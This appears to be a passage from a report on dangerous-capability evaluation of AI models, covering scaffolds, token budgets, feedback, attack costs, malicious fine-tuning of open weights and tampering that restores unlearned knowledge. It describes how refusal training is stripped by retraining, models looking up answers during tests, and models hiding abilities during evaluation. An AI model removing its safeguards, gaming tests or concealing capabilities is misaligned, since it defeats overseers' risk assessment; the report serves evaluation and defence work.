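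An evaluator comparing two models should use the same harness for both. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scored on a different harness. Some evidence suggests that a common scaffold gives a reliable ranking. Starace cites work by Ndzomga, covering 33 scaffolds, in which changing the scaffold made scores harder to predict but left the rank order stable.

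Using the same harness for every model can still put one at a disadvantage. If the harness deletes earlier reasoning, a model trained to rely on that reasoning loses more than the others. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. An evaluator can follow the same rule and publish a second comparison in which each model runs with its developer's general settings.

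To estimate risk, an evaluator should use the strongest scaffold that an actor in the threat model could use. OpenAI keeps the model's reasoning and summarises old messages in ChatGPT, so even a novice would get both features without knowing it. An evaluator who tested Astra for dangerous capabilities in a harness without them would be testing a weaker system than the one on sale. If she could run only one harness, she should choose the one with these features and accept that the result may not be comparable with those for other companies' models.

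ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure risk. But breaking into a network also requires a model to remember what it has learned over many steps, so a harness that discards the model's reasoning would probably lower scores on hacking tasks too. The effect could be much larger or smaller there, so the evaluator would have to measure it on her own proxy tasks.

### Misleading scaffold results

A more complex scaffold doesn't always improve results. METR also tried two open-source scaffolds, versions of ReAct and AutoGPT, and both did noticeably worse than its own basic scaffold with the same model. The ReAct version did very poorly until METR changed how it handled long outputs and commands that never finished. In Starace's experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% on the easier questions with the plan-first scaffold, about 23 points below its best result. An evaluator who ran only that scaffold would have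 measured about half of the model's best score. Evaluators should therefore keep the simple scaffold as a comparison even after building a better one.

She also has to read some of the transcripts, because a low score may come from a fault in the test. When Gringras tried some ready-made scaffolds, an error in the program that picked out the models' answers created a false gap of 48 points. Reading the answers alongside their scores revealed the error.

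A scaffold that suits one model may fail with another. The plan-first design that did badly with Haiku gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro its best result on the harder questions, 86%, compared with about 69% for ReAct. An evaluator who had developed her scaffold on Gemini and then tested Haiku would have exaggerated the difference between them. METR acknowledged that it may have similarly overstated the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in its own experiment, because it had worked mostly on its GPT-4 agents and reused the same techniques for GPT-3.5 Turbo. As with prompts, the remedy is to put equal effort into tuning the scaffold for each model.

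Tools can also give the model access to the answers. The answers to the GAIA questions that Starace used are public, and Starace warns that the highest scores on the easier questions, around 85%, may partly reflect memorised answers. A model with a browser could also look up a published answer during the test. A model with a command line could get the answers from the answer file or the scoring program if it has access to either. Either leak would look like a large gain from the tool.

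The evaluator can search the transcripts for answers that appeared in a tool's output before the model submitted them. She can also compare how much the tool helps on published tasks and on new ones. Suppose a browser raises success from 10% to 30% on 200 published tasks, but only from 10% to 12% on 100 tasks of similar difficulty that she wrote herself (invented figures). Most of the gain on the published tasks then probably comes from looking up solutions. A real attacker could look things up too, so she shouldn't dismiss every gain from a browser. General documentation about a type of software would help against a real company that uses it, unlike a published solution to one practice exercise.

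## Testing inference compute and repeated attempts

A scaffold helps only while the model has tokens left. Evaluators usually measure test-time compute, also called inference compute, in tokens. Evaluators who vary it must also decide whether to use it for one long attempt or several short ones, and whether to tell the model when an answer is wrong.

### Running out of room

An agent uses far more tokens than it writes, because the scaffold resends the whole record of the attempt at every step. Suppose each step of a break-in adds 2,000 tokens to the record. By step 60 the record holds 120,000 tokens, but the model has read about 3.7 million in total. With a budget of 1 million tokens, the agent would have to stop at step 31. If the break-in takes 60 steps, the agent will fail the test however skilled the model is.

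For 289 software and cyber tasks, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person would take with the fewest tokens any agent needed. Tasks that would take a person longer also tend to need more tokens, so a fixed token budget rules out the longest tasks first. One of AISI's cyber ranges, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

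The rate at which token needs rise with task length is less certain. On AISI's fitted curve, a task ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, but its rough figures (thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour, billions for a week) seem to rise faster. *Think Fast* (2026) found that reasoning tokens rise about 15-fold when the human solving time rises tenfold. An evaluator can conclude that 2 million tokens is far too few for a 20-hour task but can't calculate the right budget from these relationships.

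The difference can determine how she classifies a model. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. If the threshold were 20%, the larger budget would be an enabling condition.

### Long attempts, short attempts and feedback

An evaluator with a budget of 10 million tokens can run one attempt of that length or ten independent attempts of 1 million each. All ten short attempts would fail at the 60-step break-in. But if the task is short and the model often starts with a bad idea, ten fresh starts may do better than one long attempt built on the first idea.

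A tester can also let the model submit several answers within one attempt. How much this helps depends partly on whether the model learns that an answer was wrong. Researchers use the term "oracle feedback" for a signal that is always correct. Some real actors have something close to this, but others don't.

| Actor | Feedback on whether an attempt worked |
|---|---|
| Programmer attacking their own copy of a program | Immediate, reliable and free |
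| Intruder attacking a company's server | Immediate and mostly reliable, but failures may alert the defenders |
| Fraudster sending persuasive messages | Delayed and noisy, since only some people reply |
| Novice following a plan for a laboratory procedure | Slow and expensive, and a failure may not show which step went wrong |

An expert in the novice's place could reject some bad plans before trying them, so the user's skill partly substitutes for feedback.

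### AISI's study of seven benchmarks

The most thorough test of these choices is AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which covered 12 models and seven benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the model does | Tasks | Token cap per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Completes jobs at a command line | 86 | 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixes and extends real software | 100 | 30 million |
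| FrontierMath | Solves expert-level mathematics problems | 12 | 10 million |
| HealthBench (hard subset) | Answers medical queries | 100 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answers expert questions from many fields | 100 | 5 million |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | Retrieves hidden data from practice systems | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Attacks a simulated company network in 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

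The main experiment used the first five benchmarks and six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Each model made five attempts at every task with feedback and five without, for a total of nearly 24,000 attempts. The cyber results came from earlier AISI runs under similar rules, but only with feedback. Those runs tested ten models on the capture-the-flag tasks and five on The Last Ones.

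Every model in the main experiment used the same ReAct scaffold with three additions:

1. The token caps were one to three orders of magnitude above the usual defaults.
2. When the record passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced its earlier parts with a summary that the model wrote. This is called context compaction, and it lets an attempt continue after the full record has become too long for the model to read.
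3. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. If a separate model judged three or more answers in a row to be equivalent, the attempt ended.

With oracle feedback, the model was told whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, its score), and the attempt stopped at the first correct answer. Without feedback, the model was told only that the scaffold had saved its answer.

In both conditions, one correct answer anywhere in the attempt counted as a success. The no-feedback scores therefore describe a user who can pick the right answer out of several, even though the model can't. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, success rates without feedback fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, because models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

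### The cumulative curve and its slope

McFadyen and colleagues plot success against tokens used. Let s be an attempt's final score (1 or 0 on most benchmarks) and κ the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The attempt's curve, S(t), is 0 until the token count t reaches κ, and s from then on. Averaging S(t) over all attempts gives the benchmark's curve.

Suppose five attempts are each capped at 10 million tokens. Three succeed, after 0.4 million, 3 million and 8 million tokens, and two fail. The success rate S is then 20% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. One set of long attempts therefore gives the success rate at every smaller budget, provided that the model's behavior doesn't depend on its budget.

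The slope at the cap shows whether the curve was still rising when the test stopped:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) ÷ log₁₀(2)

Here y is the success rate in percent. Suppose the success rate in a larger test is 41% at 5 million tokens and 44% at the test's cap of 10 million. Then g is 3 ÷ 0.301, or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the curve kept that slope, the success rate at 100 million tokens would be about 54%, but the slope could change.

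McFadyen and colleagues describe growth as weak when g is below 1, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. A model can exceed that threshold with very few successes. With 71 capture-the-flag tasks and five attempts at each, two late successes give a g of about 1.9. On FrontierMath, with 12 tasks, a single late success in one feedback condition gives a g of about 5.5. A model with g above 1 may therefore be improving quickly or hardly at all.

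### What larger budgets added

The usual budgets in the next table are partly estimates, because 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token limit. Where a usual budget is a range, the table uses the top of it. The last column, calculated for this report, divides each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Cap | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
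|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 points |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

The two large gains have margins of 10 to 11 points either way, so models differed a great deal. TerminalBench's budget grew by only 37%. Relative to that small increase, it gained almost as much as FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the cap, so it probably doesn't belong with the software benchmark below it, although the two look similar. HealthBench scores barely changed, although the budget grew more than 600-fold.

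The small gains on software tasks also depend on how large the usual token budgets already were. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. An evaluator who stopped at 1 million tokens would have missed most of that gain.

All ten models were labelled as still improving at 50 million tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks, but each label could be based on just two late successes. AISI's earlier study with Irregular gives better evidence. About 8% of AISI's tasks in that study were not solved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

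### The effect of feedback

Letting a model submit more than one answer raised success on all five main benchmarks, by 6 to 17 points on average. Oracle feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission raised success by 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points with it. On SWE-Bench Pro, feedback increased the gain from 12.7 to 16.0 points. It had no statistically significant effect on eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

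The 25.2 points would be a poor estimate for most real users, because someone who asks an expert question usually has nobody to check the answers. Even the 9.3 points apply only if the user can recognise a correct answer when the model can't. McFadyen and colleagues consider oracle feedback most realistic where something outside the model can check the result, such as running code or a formal proof. Their cyber results are therefore a reasonable guide to what an intruder could do, since all of them used feedback. An evaluator testing for help with biological weapons should probably run the no-feedback condition and score only the answer that the user would choose.

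### One long attempt against ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared pass@1 and pass@10 at the same total budget, so each of the ten attempts got a tenth of the tokens. The figures are averages over the six models, with the total budget set at each benchmark's cap.

| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget at which ten became better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 tokens |
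| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

In the lower three benchmarks, the model makes gradual progress in a working environment, and a short attempt may end before it has achieved much. The upper two consist only of questions, so the model loses little by starting over.

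The HealthBench gain may be overstated. An AI model marked the answers, and its scores were often well above or below those of two stronger models. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they are about equally common in both directions. But a question counts as passed under pass@10 if any one of ten answers scores above the pass mark, so more attempts make it more likely that an upward error will produce a pass. The marking on Humanity's Last Exam was much more accurate. McFadyen and colleagues found that only one of 2,186 incorrect answers had been marked correct.

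Newer models gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. But *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), which measured solution quality on open-ended tasks, found that strong early gains later shrank, until continuing an attempt was less productive than starting independent ones. An evaluator can check both options with little extra compute by cutting off the transcripts of long attempts at a tenth of their length and counting the successes.

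### Why newer models gain more from large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues divided progress between model generations into reach (which tasks a model can solve in at least two attempts), reliability (how often it solves those tasks) and efficiency (how few tokens it needs). Their analysis covered six benchmarks and left out The Last Ones. Newer models had greater reach on all six and greater reliability on five, but used fewer tokens on only four.

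A large token budget helps more capable models more because the harder tasks they can solve tend to need more tokens. If a task takes 20 million tokens, a newer model that can solve it needs that budget to succeed, while the same budget doesn't help an older model that can't solve it. Recovering from mistakes may also matter, since small differences at each step add up over a long task. AISI says that earlier models struggled to recover from mistakes and to keep track of their progress, but McFadyen and colleagues did not measure recovery directly.

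AISI's estimates of time horizons show how much the token budget can change a comparison between models. The 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the most capable models on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend over the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. An evaluator who gave every model the smaller budget would therefore have underestimated how fast the models were improving, even though the budgets were equal.

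The pattern isn't universal. Once newer models had begun to solve tasks, they improved faster with extra tokens on the capture-the-flag tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but there was little sign of this on the other three. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set.

### Reading a plateau

A flat curve shows that more tokens, spent in the same way, stopped helping that model on those tasks, but not why. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both levelled off within the range of token budgets tested. McFadyen and colleagues think that Sonnet had reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

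The rules of a test can also cause a plateau. All HealthBench attempts without feedback, and 92% of those on SWE-Bench Pro, ended because the model kept repeating its answer. These attempts ended before reaching the token limit, so raising it would have changed little. Using the tokens differently might have helped, as the ten short HealthBench attempts suggest. TerminalBench was the exception, as 34% of its attempts without feedback ran out of tokens.

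McFadyen and colleagues used one scaffold and deliberately simple methods. They didn't, for example, move tokens from failing attempts to promising ones or have a second model choose between possible next steps. They therefore present their results as a conservative lower bound. FrontierMath's 12 tasks are too few for firm conclusions about that benchmark, and newer models may have seen some of the public problems in training. The model that ended repetitive attempts may also have been stricter on some benchmarks than on others.

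### Converting tokens into money and time

To work out which actors could afford a given point on the curve, the evaluator needs to know what the tokens cost. Developers charge different prices for new input, cached input (text that the model has already processed and can reuse) and output. Most of the tokens in a long attempt are cached input, because the scaffold keeps resending the same record.

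Suppose an attempt uses 10 million tokens: 9 million of cached input, 0.8 million of new input and 0.2 million of output. The prices below are per million tokens. Those for OpenAI's two newest models, released in November 2026, come from Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol*. The others come from Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* and Franzen's *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (2026).

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output | Cost of the attempt |
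|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $18.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 | $9.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $4.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | charged here as new | $0.50 | $1.08 |

Without the lower price for cached input, the Astra attempt would cost $86.40. An evaluator who ignored caching would therefore underestimate how many attempts the actor could afford by a factor of about five.

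AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over a simulated company network with no planted weakness in every run they completed. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million tokens and 4.7 million tokens per hour. The model's safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and an error in the network's set-up gave it a better starting position than AISI had intended.

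The next table applies these figures to two of the actors from the section on choosing conditions, treating a euro as a dollar.

| | Novice | Skilled criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the model | $100 | $200,000 |
| Tokens it buys | 43 million | 87 billion |
| Runs at the median cost | less than one | 1,190 |
| Time available | two weeks | six months |
| Median-length runs, one after another | 21 | 284 |

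The novice would run out of money before time, while the group would run out of time first unless it ran about five copies at once. The state-backed team would run stolen weights on its own computers, so the cost of chips and electricity is a better guide to its spending than a developer's prices.

The evaluator can now read the novice's result off the curve at 43 million tokens. If the test stopped at 10 million, the evaluator has only a lower bound. In the invented example with 44% at the cap and a g of 10, extending the slope would put the novice at about 50%. The novice would need access to the model without its safeguards as well as money for the tokens.

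This calculation needs regular updating. GPT-6 Astra was released less than three months later, and its median run on the same network cost $429, which lowered the price of a successful attack by about 60%. The cost also varies between runs. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run cost about $50, which even the novice could pay. Attackers may also have costs besides tokens, such as servers, commercial software or people to check the model's work. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests AI systems' judgment in experimental research, includes $2.50 per hour for the graphics processor when it plots the best of several runs against their total cost.

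Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. The figures here are invented.

| Token cap per attempt | Average cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $2 | 1% | $200 |
| 10 million | $15 | 20% | $75 |
| 50 million | $48 | 32% | $150 |

AISI suggests finding the budget at which this cost is lowest, which here is 10 million tokens. That is sensible for predicting the behaviour of a criminal who will attack any company that is cheap to break into. But it would underestimate an attacker who wants to get into one particular company, who may be willing to pay $150 for a success that a 10-million-token attempt would never produce.

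## Testing fine-tuning and access to the weights

A larger token budget lets an attacker get more out of a model without changing it. Someone who has the weights can also retrain the model, so the evaluator then has to test how it could behave after retraining as well as how it behaves on release.

### What changes when someone holds the weights

A developer that publishes the weights can no longer filter requests, watch for misuse or close accounts. The published model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but attackers can reverse that training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, which anyone can download, than from closed ones. Stolen weights pose the same problem, though at first only the thief has them.

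Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), at Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, point out in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that only one person needs the skill to retrain the model. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download. The largest models still need expensive computers to run, so Tse and colleagues expect most of the risk from those models to come from well-resourced actors.

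Closed models also need fine-tuning tests if the developer sells fine-tuning. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites 2024 research that compromised a model's safety training with ten training examples, for less than $0.20, through OpenAI's own service. It argues that restricting the release of weights doesn't fix this weakness. That is a fair point about refusals, but a company that sells fine-tuning can screen the training data, monitor the altered copy and withdraw it. An evaluator should test a fine-tuning service with those controls on, and open weights without them.

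### One arm for refusals and one for skill

An evaluator needs at least three arms to tell how much of fine-tuning's effect comes from removed refusals and how much from added skill. The figures below are for an invented example with one attempt at each of 300 tasks in each arm.

| Arm | Attempts refused | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 180 | 24 | 8% |
| Refusals removed | 3 | 57 | 19% |
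| Refusals removed, then skill training | 0 | 75 | 25% |

Removing refusals added 11 points. The released model solved 20% of the tasks it didn't refuse and the second version solved 19%, so the second version showed no sign of being more skilled. Skill training then added 6 points, but the 95% interval for that gain runs from about −1 to 13, so it could be chance. If the threshold is 20%, the observed rate crosses it only with both kinds of training.

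The skill arm should start from the version without refusals. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. An evaluator who trained the released model directly on security exercises might remove its refusals by accident and mistake the result for added skill.

Retraining can also damage a model. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, scored 59% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, but 18% after Hossain and colleagues fully retrained it to comply with harmful requests as much as possible. The retrained model would have been less useful to an attacker than its compliance suggested. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted only attacks that lowered a model's general score by no more than a tenth.

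A low score in the skill arm may only mean that the training went badly, so the evaluator should run the same check before interpreting it. She should also try several training settings and test the model at intervals during training. If success is still rising when the training budget runs out, the result is only a lower bound.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two text-only reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. Their paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), introduced the term "malicious fine-tuning" for this kind of test.

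They imagined an adversary who understands machine learning, has good training software, can collect data on a harmful subject, and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. They assumed that this adversary could not train a comparable model from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 per hour, that would cost $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. The assumption therefore seems to depend more on the adversary's expertise than on money.

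The team mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. They rewarded one version simply for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. Two other versions received skill training.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Skill training | Biology questions, with a web browser; also training against refusals | 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with a command line and a web browser |
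| Closed model for comparison | OpenAI's o3, in a version that does not refuse | o3 as released, which refused only 0.7% of the time |
| Open-weight models for comparison | DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2, Qwen3 Thinking | None |
| Main tests | Four sets of questions, plus four from SecureBio | Professional-level capture-the-flag challenges and five cyber ranges |
| Human comparison | Experts with doctorates, on some tests | None |

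The team took care to keep the model from seeing the answers. It excluded the professional cyber challenges from training and used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training. It also blocked websites that contained solutions, and saw no cheating through the browser. For biology, it created a new test from 52 laboratory procedures that scientists had used themselves and were not available online.

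### What the training changed

Fine-tuning raised the model's biology scores substantially on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the fine-tuned model beat the experts' score of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the team had added training data for that skill.

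The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On SecureBio's four tests it scored about the same as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. SecureBio also ran longer tasks and probed the model by hand. OpenAI reports that SecureBio placed the model below o3 in reliability and depth across all this work.

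Cyber scores barely moved. The fine-tuned model did slightly better on the professional challenges, but within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. Wallace and colleagues give three reasons:

- The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove.
- The browser rarely helped. The fine-tuned model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful with it in only 4%.
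- Most failures were general ones. The model wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, or gave up on promising approaches too soon.

The model had already been trained extensively in general agent skills, so the team wasn't surprised that more security exercises did little to correct these failures. The team also tried training the model on another model's successful attempts and having it choose among several next actions. Neither method added more than 4 percentage points.

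All the models scored 0% on the cyber ranges without hints. OpenAI's two accounts differ on the results with hints. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored zero "unless they were given hints", but according to the model card, no model solved any range even with them. This may be because the team tested a near-final version, while the card covers the released one.

When every model scores zero, a test can't show whether fine-tuning helped or how far each model was from succeeding. The zeros also no longer reflect what AI can do, because GPT-6.2 Astra later succeeded on AISI's hardened network.

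### The estimate of 367 attempts

Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones at least once. They fitted this version of the pass@k formula to their results:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

The added exponent, α, reflects how closely repeated attempts resemble each other. When α is 1, the formula is the ordinary one for independent attempts, each with success rate p. A lower α means the model tends to repeat its failures, so each extra attempt adds less.

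The answer is very sensitive to α. Suppose p is 20% (an invented figure).

| α | Attempts needed to reach 75% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 39 |
| 0.3 | about 440 |

Wallace and colleagues call their estimate of 367 attempts naive and give no margin of error. The model card mentions only 16 attempts per challenge, so 367 is probably well beyond the range they measured. It is best read as hundreds of attempts, if the trend continues. Wallace and colleagues think so many attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching for flaws in a private copy of a program, but would probably deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

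### Whether the results justified release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the "High" threshold in biology or cybersecurity, even after malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models, because existing ones scored nearly as well on most tests. Both conclusions contributed to its decision to release the weights, but the study had several weaknesses.

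| Weakness | Likely effect | Reply or check by Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rival open-weight models got no malicious fine-tuning | Overstates what gpt-oss adds | Most differences in set-up favour gpt-oss, so a rival that beats it probably is more capable |
| Training data were small and had gaps | Understates gpt-oss | They combined public, internal and artificial data, but accept the limitation |
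| Scaffolds were simple | Understates gpt-oss | Choosing among possible actions gave only minor gains in cyber tests |
| They did not restore the biology data that OpenAI had cut from the original training | Understates gpt-oss | o4-mini, a similar model without the same cut, did about as well in biology |

The rival models were not fine-tuned, which supports OpenAI's case, since the same training would probably have raised their scores and made gpt-oss look less exceptional. But this is irrelevant to whether gpt-oss itself could reach the High threshold. The other three weaknesses matter more for that question, and the replies address them only partly. In particular, the check on scaffolds used one fairly simple technique, while Wallace and colleagues cite work in which scaffolds that divide a task among sub-agents did better.

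METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang had pressed OpenAI on this point as outside reviewers. They read a draft of the study and unpublished details of the training, and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. Their advice led to the new biology test, more training data on laboratory mistakes and the scaffold experiment. OpenAI declined to use stronger scaffolding in every test because it expected little further gain. It may have been right, but it could have checked by running the tests that way.

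OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High threshold, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker overall, so OpenAI could reasonably place it below the threshold too. But the comparison also doesn't account for OpenAI's ability to monitor and block people who use o3, which it lacks for gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should therefore count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of capability. They don't say how much lower, so their rule doesn't determine whether gpt-oss crossed the High threshold.

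Methods developed after a model's weights are released are the hardest to test for, because people keep the weights while tools improve. Anyone who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can now have another AI model write a scaffold for it, as in the 2026 experiments by Qian and colleagues. Tests run in August 2025 could not have included this method.

The study is good evidence that a strong team using mid-2025 methods could not make gpt-oss much more capable than o3, if at all. It is much weaker evidence about what people will be able to do with the same weights in a few years. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability, and they warn that a series of releases could bring open-weight models to dangerous capability levels even if each release adds little.

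A developer can gain some time by releasing a model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI did this in 2026 with its model GLM-5.3. Selected security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions. Z.AI then widened access and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. If testers find a serious problem at an early stage, the developer can still keep the weights private.

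### Tampering as a way to test closed models

Fine-tuning is also useful for testing models whose weights will stay private. An evaluator can't try every prompt, so a model that resists all the prompts she tries may still fail on one she didn't think of. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined whether modifying the model directly could help evaluators anticipate such failures.

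The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and applied eight methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to make a model lose specific knowledge. This produced 65 models with biology knowledge suppressed to varying degrees. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. Some tampering attacks fine-tuned the weights, and others removed some of the weights or altered the model's internal signals while it ran.

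The table shows scores on multiple-choice biology questions for the original model and the best version from four of the methods. Guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

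An evaluator who used only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed almost all the knowledge, but tampering brought most of it back. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples, so the model was probably not learning the subject from scratch. TAR held up best, but its model had trouble writing fluently, so few people would have wanted to use it.

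The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. As a harder check, the researchers compared fine-tuning with a private prompt attack from AISI that most of the team could not see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. A developer could fine-tune a closed model internally and use the result as a cautious estimate of how well undiscovered prompt attacks might work. Fine-tuning can also reveal abilities that a model hides during tests.

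The estimate can be too low, since prompts did better on five models in the AISI check. A better attack may always exist, so simulated tampering gives a higher lower bound on what attackers could extract, not the "tighter upper bounds" that Tse and colleagues describe. The results also come from versions of one small model answering multiple-choice questions, and larger models may behave differently.

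### Whether safeguards survive retraining

Releasing weights would be less risky if safeguards could survive retraining. Hossain and colleagues tested whether refusals do, using nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, including five that their makers had specially hardened. For most pairs of model and attack, they tried 40 training settings and kept the most harmful result that stayed within their limit on lost ability. A scoring program rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

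At least one attack raised every model's score above 0.74. Most of these models had at most 8 billion weights, but two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, were about as easy to alter. The scores measure willingness to help and the quality of the answers. They don't show whether any model could help someone carry out a real attack.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models. Most made little difference against a full-strength attack, and some damaged the model's general ability. The effect of one defence, Booster, depended on the strength of the attack. On Qwen3-8B, Booster cut the score from 0.56 to 0.07 when the attacker was limited to 64 training steps and only 2% of the training data were harmful. Without those limits, the score stayed at 0.82 or higher.

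A defence like this might still be useful for a fine-tuning service, where the provider can limit training and screen out most harmful data. It would do little against someone who has the weights and can keep training. An evaluator should therefore be wary of a claim that a safeguard "resists fine-tuning" unless the testers report how many training steps, what data and how many settings they tried.

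### Filtering the training data

One way to keep a model from giving out dangerous knowledge is to filter that knowledge out of its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stronger filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. The models trained on filtered data had much less knowledge of the subject and showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

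They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after the initial training could withstand. This is the strongest result among these defences, but the test involved far less fine-tuning than the adversary in OpenAI's study could carry out. The 300 million tokens were about 0.05% of the 550 billion used to train each model. An adversary who spent $1 million on gpt-oss, at the assumed $2 per hour, could pay for about a quarter as much computing time as its original training used.

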